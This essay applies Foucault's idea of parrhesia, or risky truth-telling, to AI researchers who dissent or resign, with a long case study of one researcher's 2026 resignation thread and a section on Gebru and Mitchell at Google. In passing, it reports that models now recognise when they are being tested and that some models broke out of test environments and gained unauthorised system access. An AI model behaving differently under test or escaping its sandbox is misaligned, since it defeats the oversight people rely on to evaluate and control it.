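# Parrhesia and AI dissent: Foucault's account of risky truth-telling, applied to researchers and whistleblowers

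## What Foucault meant by parrhesia

Parrhesia is the ancient Greek word for frank speech. The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) used it more narrowly to mean telling a more powerful listener what one believes is true, at personal risk and from a sense of duty. Someone who practises parrhesia is a parrhesiast. Foucault devoted much of his last teaching to the subject and drew nearly all his material from Greek and Roman authors. The idea also fits, more or less well, the researchers who between 2020 and 2026 publicly criticised the companies that build the most capable AI models, resigned from them, or disclosed what went on inside them.

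In a January 1983 lecture at the Collège de France, Foucault took as his model of parrhesia a scene at the court of Dionysius the Elder, tyrant of the Sicilian city of Syracuse. The story comes from the Greek biographer Plutarch's *Dion* (trans. Bernadotte Perrin, 1918), a life of the tyrant's brother-in-law. According to Plutarch, Plato was visiting the court and argued before an audience that tyrants have less courage than anyone, and then that the just live happily and the unjust wretchedly. Dionysius felt the argument was aimed at him, and the audience's admiration for Plato annoyed him further. He asked why Plato had come to Sicily. Plato said he was looking for a virtuous man, and Dionysius replied that he had evidently not found one yet. Dion thought the quarrel was over and put Plato on a warship that was taking a Spartan named Pollis back to Greece. But Dionysius had privately asked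 Pollis to kill Plato during the voyage or, failing that, to sell him into slavery, since a just man would be equally happy as a slave. Pollis sold him on the island of Aegina.

Foucault paired this with another episode from the same chapter, translated in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s review of *The Government of Self and Others* (2011). The tyrant Dionysius punned on the name of Gelon, an earlier ruler of Syracuse, calling him the laughing stock (*gelōs*) of Sicily. The courtiers pretended to laugh. Dion told Dionysius that people had trusted him with power because of Gelon, and that because of Dionysius they would never trust anyone again. Dionysius tolerated the remark.

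Plato lost his freedom while Dion kept his place, presumably because Dionysius tolerated more from a brother-in-law than from a visiting philosopher. Foucault considered both men parrhesiasts because neither could know in advance what would happen to him for speaking. He contrasted their speech with what philosophers of language call a performative utterance, a sentence that brings about what it states. When the chair of a meeting declares it open, the meeting is open, and everyone knows beforehand that the words will have this effect because the chair's office gives them that force. Dion's rebuke had no such settled effect. It exposed him to a risk of unknown size, and on Foucault's reading his authority to deliver it came from his courage, not his position.

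### The lectures

Foucault planned a book on this material but did not live to publish it, according to Columbia Law School's *The Government of Self and Others*, a seminar guide to the 1983 course. His account of parrhesia therefore survives mainly in records of his lectures and talks. He first discussed the notion in his Paris course of early 1982, as Fruchaud and Bert note in *Un inédit de Michel Foucault* (2012), and gave a talk on it at the University of Grenoble that May. The journal *Anabases* printed the talk in French in 2012, and *Critical Inquiry* published an English version in 2015, which Progressive Geographies' *Foucault on Parrēsia* (2015) announced. Foucault taught the Paris course *The Government of Self and Others* from January to March 1983. In October and November 1983, he gave six lectures in English at the University of California, Berkeley, under the title "Discourse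 and Truth". He taught his last Paris course, *The Courage of Truth*, from February to the end of March 1984 and died that June.

All of these texts are transcripts, and they are not equally reliable. For the Paris courses, the editor, Frédéric Gros, worked from audience members' recordings, and for 1983 at least he transcribed them as literally as he could. Joseph Pearson, who attended the Berkeley lectures, compiled the book that most English readers know, Foucault (2001), *Fearless Speech*, from tapes. He cut repetitions, worked answers to students' questions into the text, substituted clearer translations of some of the Greek and revised numerous sentences, and he says that Foucault neither wrote nor corrected the result. Columbia Law School (2016) lists the book as a partial and inaccurate version. A full English text did not appear until University of Chicago Press's *Discourse and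 Truth and Parresia* (2019). Pearson's edition is more reliable for the substance of what Foucault said than for his exact words.

### Five elements

Foucault gave his fullest definition of parrhesia in the first Berkeley lecture, on 10 October 1983, where he broke its meaning into frankness, truth, danger, criticism and duty.

*Parrhesia* involves frankness. The word combines *pan* (everything) with *rhema* (what someone says). A frank speaker holds nothing back, makes it obvious that the opinion is their own, and uses the most direct words available. Speakers stop being frank when they turn to rhetoric, which Foucault describes as a set of techniques for winning over an audience whatever the speaker believes.

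The reviewer of *The Government of Self and Others* finds that contrast too sharp and argues that it holds at best for Plato's portrait of the Sophists, the paid teachers of argument in classical Greece. Isocrates and Cicero were orators who cared about truth, and Aristotle considered the speaker's character an orator's most effective means of proof. The reviewer also doubts that frank speech can achieve anything without some persuasive technique. The objection seems right, and it matters for modern cases. Someone who spends a week drafting a resignation letter is still being frank, provided the polish does not hide what they think.

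At Berkeley, Foucault required **truth** as well as sincerity. The parrhesiast says what is true and knows that it is true. A sincere speaker who is wrong does not meet this requirement, and neither does someone whose ignorant or reckless talk passes for candour, which the Greeks came to call parrhesia in a bad sense.

Foucault says the Greeks saw no difficulty in how a speaker could be sure he had the truth, because they took good moral character as proof that he had access to it. He never found an ancient text in which a parrhesiast doubted that he had the truth. He also thought that parrhesia in this strict sense could no longer occur in a modern framework of knowledge, where since Descartes a thinker has had to find certainty in the evidence before his own mind. Earlier the same year, in Paris, he had given a less demanding definition of parrhesia as a sincerely expressed conviction.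 Only this definition is usable for a warning about a technology whose effects nobody yet knows, but it doesn't explain how the speaker can tell that he is right. When the oligarchs who ruled Athens ordered Socrates to arrest Leon of Salamis, he refused because the arrest was unjust. The reviewer of *The Government of Self and Others* asks how Socrates could tell that it was unjust unless he knew what justice was, a question Foucault does not answer.

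**Danger.** A person is a parrhesiast only if telling the truth exposes them to some harm. A grammar teacher who tells children the truth, and has no doubts about it, is not a parrhesiast because the teacher risks nothing by speaking. A king generally cannot be one for the same reason.

Foucault counts harms less serious than death. A person who tells a friend that he is behaving badly may lose the friendship, and a politician who contradicts the majority may lose popularity. This broad definition is useful, but it means that knowing a speaker took some risk is not very informative. Each case requires working out what the speaker could have lost and how likely the loss was.

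**Criticism.** The danger must come from the listener, who has to be more powerful than the speaker and could be hurt or angered by the truth. A defendant who lets slip something incriminating at a trial may be sincere, correct and in serious danger, but this is not parrhesia, because the words do not criticise the listener. Criticising someone less powerful does not count either, so a father who corrects his child is not a parrhesiast, though a pupil who corrects a teacher may be. Foucault also allows for self-criticism, as when someone confesses a fault to a person with the power to punish it.

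Parrhesia involves a sense of duty. The speaker is free to keep silent but speaks because it seems wrong not to. A criminal uses parrhesia if he confesses unprompted, from a sense of moral obligation, but not if his judges force him to confess.

Foucault's counter-examples show why he wanted all five conditions together. The grammar teacher tells the truth but is in no danger for doing so. The defendant is in danger because of what he says, but he isn't criticizing anyone. A prisoner under torture may tell a dangerous truth to the person it condemns and still not be a parrhesiast, since he had no choice about speaking.

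### From the assembly to the street

Parrhesia began as a political practice of Athenian democracy. Foucault distinguished it from *isegoria*, every citizen's equal right under the constitution to address the assembly. Parrhesia was the use a few citizens made of that right when they said what they thought best for the city and tried to persuade the others. Foucault's example of parrhesia working well was the statesman Pericles. The speaker had less power than his audience, since the assembly could exile him, but he was not at the bottom of society. Women, slaves and foreigners were mostly excluded, and in Euripides' play *Ion* the hero can hope to speak freely in Athens only once he learns that his mother is Athenian.

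By the fourth century BCE, critics of the democracy thought the arrangement no longer worked. In 355 BCE the orator Isocrates told the Athenians that they habitually drove every speaker from the platform except those who supported their desires. If anyone may speak and the crowd rewards whoever pleases it, honest speakers put themselves at risk by being frank, and other speakers have no need to be. Foucault warns that most of the surviving complaints come from writers who sided with the aristocrats or at least distrusted democracy, so the decline may look worse in the record than it was.

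The setting for parrhesia changed as monarchies replaced self-governing cities. Signe Larsen's *Parrēsia* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2014) follows Foucault in reading Plato's *Seventh Letter*, about his dealings with Syracuse, as part of a general move of politics from the assembly and the marketplace to the court. There the frank speaker was an adviser whose task was to improve the ruler, who governed everyone else. Ribard's *Foucault* (2008) describes parrhesia as changing from a citizen's obligation into an aid that the wise man gives the prince. The practice now depended heavily on the personalities of the adviser and the ruler. No constitution protected the adviser, who had at most a parrhesiastic pact, an understanding that he would risk telling the truth and the ruler would listen without punishing him. Greek historians therefore judged kings partly by how they treated advisers who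 criticised them.

Socrates practised a form of parrhesia that did not need an assembly or a court. Plato never calls him a parrhesiast (the noun is later), but Foucault thought the role fitted him and used the *Laches* to illustrate it. In that dialogue, two fathers ask two generals, Nicias and Laches, whether their sons should learn to fight in heavy armour from a travelling instructor. The generals disagree, and everyone turns to Socrates, who is younger than they are and has no special competence in military training. Laches accepts him as an examiner because he has seen him behave bravely at the battle of Delium, and so believes that Socrates' conduct will match his fine words. Socrates soon sets aside the question about the instructor and makes his listeners give an account of how they live, testing whether their lives agree with the principles they profess. Foucault compares him to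 a touchstone, the black stone on which a dealer rubs gold to see whether it is genuine.

The Cynics, philosophers who claimed descent from Socrates and prized self-sufficiency above everything, preached to crowds in the street, insulted the powerful and used their own way of living as the main example of what they taught. At the Isthmian games the most famous of them, Diogenes, saw two horses fighting and put a victor's crown on the one that stood its ground, which raised the question of what the crown rewarded in a human athlete. Foucault dwells longest on the meeting of Diogenes and Alexander the Great as the Greek orator Dio Chrysostom imagined it. Diogenes orders the king out of his sunlight, calls him a bastard and tells him that a man who carries weapons must be afraid. When Alexander is close to violence, Diogenes invites him to use his spear but adds that he will hear the truth from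 nobody else, and Alexander stays and listens.

Foucault told his Berkeley audience that the political and Socratic forms of parrhesia appeared at nearly the same time and differed mostly in how long they lasted, so he did not mean them as a strict sequence.

### Risk and courage

Foucault devoted much of his 1984 course to the Cynics. In *Introducing The Courage of Truth*, Harcourt identifies two shifts in his emphasis by then. Foucault had moved from politics to ethics, or from speech about war and taxes to speech about how people should live. He had also moved from the risk to the courage of the person who takes it. In February 1984 he said that this courage, in its minimal form, consists in risking the relationship with the listener that made it possible to speak. For example, an adviser who offends the king may never get another audience. Foucault now attributed courage to the listener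 as well, who has to agree to hear something hurtful.

Risk depends on the situation, and an outsider can often estimate it by asking who has power over whom and how they have treated earlier critics. Courage depends on what the speaker knew and feared. Someone who speaks without noticing the danger takes a risk but shows no courage, while someone who expects ruin shows courage even if they get only a polite reply.

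Neither quality makes a statement true. A researcher could meet every condition on the speaker's conduct and still be wrong about AI, and a company spokesman who risks nothing could be right. Foucault closed the Berkeley lectures by separating two lines of inquiry that he traced back to Greek philosophy. The first, which he called the analytics of truth, concerns how to make sure that a statement is true. The second, which he called the critical tradition, concerns who is able to tell the truth, about what, with what consequences and in what relation to power. He placed his own work in the critical tradition. He was interested in truth-telling as an activity and as a social role, that of the parrhesiast, which in 1984 he set beside those of the prophet, the sage and the technician. University of Chicago Press points out in presenting the lectures that he was not pleading for free speech.

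### Whistleblowing, dissent and resignation

Current English has no everyday word for parrhesia. It has several for conduct that overlaps with it, and they are easy to run together.

Whistleblowing is the disclosure, by a member or former member of an organisation, of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may act on it. An engineer who sends a regulator a test result that her employer has hidden is a whistleblower, whether or not she signs her name and whatever she thinks of the company. Dissent is open disagreement with an organisation's course, whether or not it discloses anything secret. The same engineer dissents if she argues at a staff meeting that the company should postpone a launch, even if everyone in the room has seen the same data. In a public resignation, a person leaves a post and tells outsiders why. The reasons may contain a disclosure or a disagreement, or be too general to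 count as either. The engineer could do all three within a year if she argued against the launch, lost the argument, resigned with a public letter and then took the test result to a legislator.

Each of these can occur without parrhesia. An anonymous tip may be accurate and valuable, but it lacks part of the frankness parrhesia requires, because the speaker does not openly present the opinion as their own. Most whistleblowers also take their information to an authority that can overrule the person they accuse, whereas Plato addressed Dionysius to his face. Dissent comes closest to speech in the Athenian assembly, but in an organisation that welcomes argument it may lack the element of danger. An employer cannot dismiss someone who has already resigned, so whether that person still risks anything depends on what other hold the company has over them, for instance through shares, contracts or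 their reputation in a small field.

The labels alone are therefore of little use, and each case of an AI researcher who warns about an employer needs checking against the five elements. Did the researcher say, under their own name, everything they thought relevant? Is what they said true or, where nobody can yet know, did they at least believe it? What could they lose, and could the people they criticised take it from them? Were they free to say nothing?

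## Sincerity, tested on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

A sincere speaker says what they believe. Foucault's parrhesiast must also present the belief as their own and stand by it afterwards. At Berkeley, Foucault expressed this attitude roughly as "I am the one who thinks this". A barrister who tells a jury that her client is innocent may believe it, but she speaks for the client, and nobody calls her a liar if she had private doubts. A parrhesiast does not have that excuse. In the 1983 Paris course, Foucault described the speaker as binding himself both to what he says and to the fact of having said it, so that he accepts the consequences.

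In February 1984, Foucault said that rhetoric lacks this bond between the speaker and what he says. It binds the listener to a conclusion, whereas the parrhesiast binds himself to his words and may lose the listener by saying them. Foucault had been less strict in 1982, when he allowed that a philosopher might borrow from rhetoric as a tactic. He also knew that plain speech can be a technique. At Berkeley he cited Quintilian, the Roman teacher of oratory, who discussed frank speech among the figures that stir an audience, though he thought genuine frankness was the least artificial thing there is. In the same passage, Quintilian adds that people often hide flattery behind feigned frankness.

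A listener cannot see whether a speaker believes what he says, so the Greek writers Foucault studied looked at how the speaker lived. In Plato's *Laches*, the general Laches, who had seen Socrates behave bravely in battle, says he loves to hear a man whose conduct fits his speech. He compares such a man to a musician who has tuned his own life instead of a lyre. When a man's conduct does not fit his speech, Laches dislikes the speech, and the better it is, the more he dislikes it. On Foucault's reading, Socrates is entitled to speak frankly and to ask other men how they live because his words and his life are in harmony.

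The Cynics took the idea further. Foucault drew on the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who compared the Cynic to a scout. The scout goes ahead to find out what is friendly or hostile to human beings, then reports back truthfully. A scout with a household might distort the report to protect it, so the Cynic had no household. His cloak, staff and begging bag showed that he had little an enemy could take.

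Hardship can also mislead an audience about a speaker's sincerity. The satirist Lucian wrote a hostile account of Peregrinus, a Cynic of the second century CE whom Foucault also discussed. Peregrinus gave his inheritance to his home town. Later he burned himself to death near the Olympic games, as he had announced years earlier that he would. Lucian thought he did it for fame. A speaker may live by his words because he believes them, or because he has noticed that audiences trust people who do.

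### The thread of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher then aged 27, had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), he changed companies in search of a more cautious approach. Pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data, makes models more capable and is not safety work, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher.

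On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. In the first, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" and racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. Elsewhere in the thread he warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources.

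Coxon criticised his two employers on different grounds. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. The technology blogger paddo (2026) quotes two of his later posts in *I Agree With Jacob*. In one, Coxon objected to a private company launching the final phase of AI development from its own chat channels. In the other, he wrote that a solution might need costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

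One of Coxon's posts, reproduced in full in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential*, is about other people's sincerity. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose wording that will sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. In Foucault's terms, he was accusing them of rhetoric, that is, of fitting their public words to the audience and withholding what they believed.

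Coxon is less frank here. He speaks for himself when he calls the companies irresponsible and says that no other human activity is so dangerous, but his most alarming sentence reports what other people think. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people there hold the belief, but Coxon names none of the executives, so a reader cannot check the report against anyone in particular. The sentence also fits awkwardly with the one about OpenAI, because staff who have not taken in the danger can hardly be in earnest about it.

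Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that AI will kill everyone can sincerely say that it "could", but many readers will hear something closer to a forecast. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Coxon gave a more everyday picture on television five days after the thread. He told ABC News that nobody had time to think about the risks constantly, and that conversations about them came up perhaps a couple of times a week wherever one worked in the company.

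Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September, paddo counted 169 million views of the opening post, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 post explaining his resignation from OpenAI. Far fewer people saw the rest of Coxon's thread. The post about executives' private fear had 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (10 September 2026) embedded it. Most of the audience therefore judged Coxon by the opening post or by press reports of it, so that post's omissions matter.

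### What he left out, gave up and kept

Coxon wrote that he had spent the last three years doing pretraining research at both companies. That is accurate on any account of his career, but he did not say how long he had worked at Anthropic. Fortune's headline was about what he saw in three years at "the lab", meaning Anthropic, although the article correctly mentions both employers.

Sources disagree about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview published the day after the thread, Coxon told Mills (2026) that he had been there for just four months, which would put his start in early May. paddo also says four months, but cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. In a reply that Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that anyone could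 reach so definite a conclusion after six weeks in the job.

Bremmer's remark is about how much Coxon could have learned, not whether he meant what he wrote, and a person can be sincere after six weeks. Whether he let readers overestimate his time inside Anthropic is a harder question for his sincerity. The wording of the opening post made that mistake easy. He corrected it within a day by volunteering the four months to Axios, though to a much smaller audience.

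All of these figures are below six months, when, according to Coxon, Anthropic employees' equity begins to vest. He told Mills that he left two months before that point and so had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering the suspicion that frightening talk about AI is a form of advertising, which would make it the kind of disguised flattery Quintilian had in mind.

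The answer works for Anthropic but is incomplete for the industry, because Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI. If alarm about AI raises the price of every leading company, he stands to gain from it. But he told a huge audience that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly and raised the possibility of a ban on improving its main product, while the company was preparing a public share offering at a reported target valuation of more than $1 trillion. He probably wasn't trying to make his OpenAI shares more valuable.

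Coxon gave up the chance to earn his equity by staying another two months, though the headline on the Mills interview is that he gave up the equity itself. Nolan reports that Anthropic was aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the shares may have been worth a great deal, but neither article gives their value. Coxon's choice is informative because he could have collected his shares in November and then published the same seven posts. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work and, Mills presumes, after their stock had vested.

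That is decent evidence that he meant them, even if he gave up the shares because a warning just before a stock market listing would attract more attention than one afterwards. Someone who gives up that much money to influence how companies build AI presumably cares how they build it.

Coxon did not give up enough to meet the Cynics' standard. Epictetus' scout owns nothing that could bias his report, but Coxon kept a stake in a company he accuses of gambling with people's lives. Employees of private companies usually cannot sell their shares whenever they like, and Foucault never made poverty a condition of parrhesia. Still, Laches would have noticed the stake, because he judges speakers by whether their lives match their words.

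In the same interview, Coxon also admitted to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, since a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in overseeing its models. He thought people sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped them justify pushing ahead. According to Mills, Coxon finally left because of the pressure to race and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models, which now routinely recognise when someone is testing them.

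This admission is consistent with his post saying that neither company is acting responsibly if taking part in the race at all is irresponsible, as he argued about Anthropic in the thread, though it can look like a retreat. Many readers of the opening post must have assumed that he had watched the company do something wrong. A speaker interested only in the effect would have left them with that assumption, so the admission seems better evidence of sincerity than the lost equity. It also narrows what he disclosed. Apart from the private fears of unnamed executives, Coxon mainly reported that he disagreed with a strategy, so the thread is dissent with a small element of whistleblowing, despite the word "whistleblower" in the Axios headline.

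### A conviction older than the job

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards general AI, thinks the press told Coxon's story in the wrong order. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon is a capable engineer, with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad and a background in mathematics at Cambridge, but argues that he believed in an AI catastrophe before he trained a model.

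Goertzel's evidence concerns Coxon's ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and measure it carefully, and many of whom regard advanced AI as the greatest threat to the long-term future. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London institution that calls itself a college of political technology and has reportedly received money from two of the movement's funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Coxon also told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of the next few years, and Goertzel concludes that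 Coxon's agenda is advocacy.

Some of this evidence is weak. A fellowship at an institution with effective altruist donors does not make the fellow an effective altruist. The scholarship would be better evidence, but Goertzel himself calls the exact sum "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Two days before Goertzel, paddo called the funding claims thin but also unanswered. Goertzel also mentions in passing that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes him an unlikely backer of an attack on the company.

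Even if all of this is true, it does not show that Coxon was insincere. Goertzel does not really claim that it does, since he grants that the fear "seems heartfelt". Foucault's condition is that the speaker holds the belief and stands by it, regardless of when he acquired it. Plato, for example, already believed that tyranny was bad before he met Dionysius. If anything, Coxon's fear is less likely to be a pose adopted for the occasion if he already had it as a student of these questions, when he had no famous employer to denounce.

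An early conviction changes what a listener can learn from the resignation. An engineer who joins without worries and leaves frightened has probably seen something alarming, whereas one who was frightened from the start may have seen the same thing or may have interpreted everything in light of what he already thought. Goertzel's real complaint is that Coxon looked at the companies through an ideological lens and did not present himself that way. This has some force as a complaint about frankness, because a frank speaker holds back nothing relevant. But Coxon's move to Anthropic for the sake of caution already pointed to an earlier worry, and The Brussels Times reported it the day after the thread. It is hard to say whether a seven-post announcement also had to mention a four-year-old scholarship.

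The chronology is a more serious problem for Coxon under Laches' test. He believed by 2022 that AI might end humanity, then spent three years making AI models more powerful. The careers advice to work from within explains a job in safety research better than one in pretraining. His views may have hardened gradually, as his account of the final months suggests. He may also have thought that a cautious company had to stay at the front, which is the same reasoning he criticised Anthropic for.

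Foucault counted self-criticism as a possible form of parrhesia, so Coxon could have written that he had helped to run the race. In the opening post he wrote that "they" are racing, as if he had been watching. Resigning did at least bring his conduct into line with his words from then on, and The Brussels Times says he quit the industry altogether. Chat GPT Is Eating the World asks whether he would have done more good by staying to help Anthropic with safety. He might have, but staying in his own job would have meant continuing the work he was warning against.

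### Publicity and frankness

Critics also pointed to signs that Coxon and others had prepared the announcement. According to paddo's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Goertzel thinks Coxon timed his resignation for the greatest effect, as part of a well-orchestrated strategy by an organised ideological group to manipulate the media.

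The newspaper article is good evidence of preparation. Coxon must have talked to a reporter beforehand, presumably after the paper agreed to hold the story until he was ready. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo that anyone leaving with a message would use. The quick sharing is weaker evidence, because anyone who followed the subject could have read the article first and been waiting for the thread. The three people who shared it may have planned to, or they may just spend a lot of time on X.

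Planning of this kind does not turn frankness into rhetoric in Foucault's sense, since an embargo affects only the timing of a statement and the speaker is still bound by it. The Cynics also sought out crowds. Diogenes crowned his horse at a festival that drew spectators from all over Greece, and nobody supposes that the large audience made him less sincere. Likewise, having a newspaper behind them does not make the seven posts less sincere.

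The contrast becomes useful again when technique changes what is said. If an adviser had told Coxon to write "three years at both" because "four months" would sound feeble, or to drop the admission that he had seen no compromise on safety, he would have been choosing what to say about himself by how well it persuaded. That would have brought him somewhat closer to the barrister, who picks the facts that help. No source reports such advice. The opening post has the features one would expect from it, but a person writing alone, upset and short of space, might easily have produced the same text.

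Coxon's later account of his hopes is harder to reconcile with his preparation. He told ABC News on 13 September that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response" and that the level of engagement had surprised him. His surprise is believable, since no other resignation from an AI company had drawn nearly as much engagement. But he had arranged for a national newspaper to quote him the evening he announced his resignation, which suggests he wanted some response. The charitable reading is that he expected some newspaper coverage and a few days of attention within the industry, and that by "big" he meant a response the size of the one he got.

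### The disputed denial

On 24 September the media company Pirate Wires made a more specific accusation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces the company's X announcement on the discussion site Free Republic. Pirate Wires wrote that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisation, but its sources said a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. Pirate Wires said the firm represents many of the most prominent AI safety campaigners. One source, described as having direct knowledge, said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known figure in the movement, to coincide with Coxon's going public.

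In the announcement, Pirate Wires does not name its sources, quote Coxon's denial, say when he made it, or include a reply from him or DEY.

When Coxon engaged DEY., if he did, matters most. After more than 100 million views in a night, every news programme in the United States may have wanted to talk to a 27-year-old with no press office. If he turned to DEY. only then, his earlier statement that he was working with nobody was true when he made it. If the firm was already arranging his appearances when he denied outside help, the statement was false, unless he took "working with" to mean something narrower, such as taking money or instructions. The claim about Soares doesn't settle this. It would show that DEY. knew the date in advance, but the firm could have learned it from a journalist or a friend of Coxon's before he engaged it, or without his ever doing so.

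A firm that books interviews does roughly what the embargo did. It gets the speaker an audience, but he still has to say what he thinks. Pirate Wires argues that the public has an interest in knowing who backs a person with such influence on how governments regulate AI, which is a reasonable argument for disclosure. A listener who knew that the same firm represented a whole movement might also want to hear from somebody outside that movement. But a client of DEY. can be as sincere as anyone else, and Coxon could have admitted to the arrangement in one sentence with little harm to himself.

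A knowing denial would be worse than the help, because it would itself be insincere. The parrhesiast asks listeners to believe that he says what he thinks, and the Cynic gave them a reason to believe it by living in the open. A speaker who hides how he came to be speaking takes that reason away, even if he believes every word about the danger. A false denial about DEY. would show that Coxon was willing to mislead an audience when the truth might weaken his case, which is much the same thing he had accused the executives of in his thread. It would not prove that he was pretending to be afraid of AI, since people do tell small lies to defend causes they sincerely believe in.

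The damage to the warning would be uneven. Listeners depend largely on Coxon's word for what executives told him in private and why he left before his equity vested, so they would have to trust those accounts less. They do not need his word for the incidents of the summer of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Fortune reported.

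## Danger: what AI researchers risk by speaking

The Berkeley lectures suggest two reasons why Foucault made danger a condition of parrhesia. First, someone who tells a tyrant the truth could have stayed safe by keeping quiet, and Foucault says such a person prefers being a truth-teller to living on while false to himself. The tyrant Dionysius never faced that choice, because nobody at his court could punish him for what he said. Second, the audience can judge the speaker's sincerity by his courage, which Foucault calls a kind of "proof," and people can show courage only when they have something to fear.

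Ross (2008), in *Why is ‘speaking the truth’ fearless?*, points out that Foucault's Berkeley account of truth-telling is far from his work of the 1970s. Foucault had argued then that power produces the truths it needs, so nobody could simply hold up the truth against it from outside. At Berkeley he treats truth-telling as admirable. For Ross, the clearest sign of the change is the danger speakers face, which gives them a personal stake in their words and makes telling the truth an ethical act.

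In the passage about proof, Foucault explains "something dangerous" as something "different from what the majority believes". This explanation is too broad, since many unpopular opinions are safe to express, such as the claim that AI might kill everyone. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that staff at the leading companies had always been free to worry about this in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He was objecting to an open letter in which current and former employees asked for a right to warn. The blogger thezvi reproduces the exchange in *OpenAI #8* and doubts that confidentiality was the only red line. But Achiam is probably right that the subject itself was not dangerous. Employees took a risk when they spoke about their employer.

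A parrhesiast risks at least the relationship with the listener, and for an AI researcher much of that relationship consists of access to the company's work. Someone inside a company can try unreleased models, read test results and question the people who ran the tests. A critic who leaves loses all of this at once, and their knowledge soon goes out of date because the field changes every few months.

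### How a company can hurt a critic

Dismissal is the simplest way to punish a researcher for speaking. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A dismissed researcher loses their salary and inside access, and usually any unvested shares.

A company can keep financial leverage over employees even after they leave. Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, in stages as they keep working. To sell vested shares in a private company, they usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy shares from staff and may decide who takes part.

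A company can also sue a critic for allegedly disclosing a trade secret or breaking a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* explains why such a clause can frighten even someone who has no shares left. According to the paper, former employees who signed OpenAI's exit agreement became personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost them more than they owned.

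Blacklisting is harder to observe, because employers rarely explain why they did not hire someone. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their managers know one another. thezvi describes a common argument that no company will want to employ outspoken safety researchers, because they might one day leak its secrets. A researcher turned away for this reason experiences it as punishment, even if the company sees it as ordinary caution.

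Researchers who speak out also risk their friendships. Their colleagues may be flatmates or former classmates, and may own shares that could lose value if the public believes the criticism. Foucault's example of telling a friend an unwelcome truth fits this case almost exactly, except that the researcher may offend many friends at once.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. They had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models, the kind of AI system that later powered ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* covered the energy these models use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was building such models and already used them in its search engine.

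In November 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google refused. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, complaining about how the company had treated her and advising colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her.

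Google rejected Gebru's conditions and accepted what it called her resignation with immediate effect, citing her email to the group as behaviour unfit for a manager. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, when the company needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had offered to discuss leaving but had not resigned.

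Mitchell defended Gebru publicly and looked for evidence of how Google had treated her. According to press reports, she used automated scripts to search her own work messages for examples of discrimination. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal.

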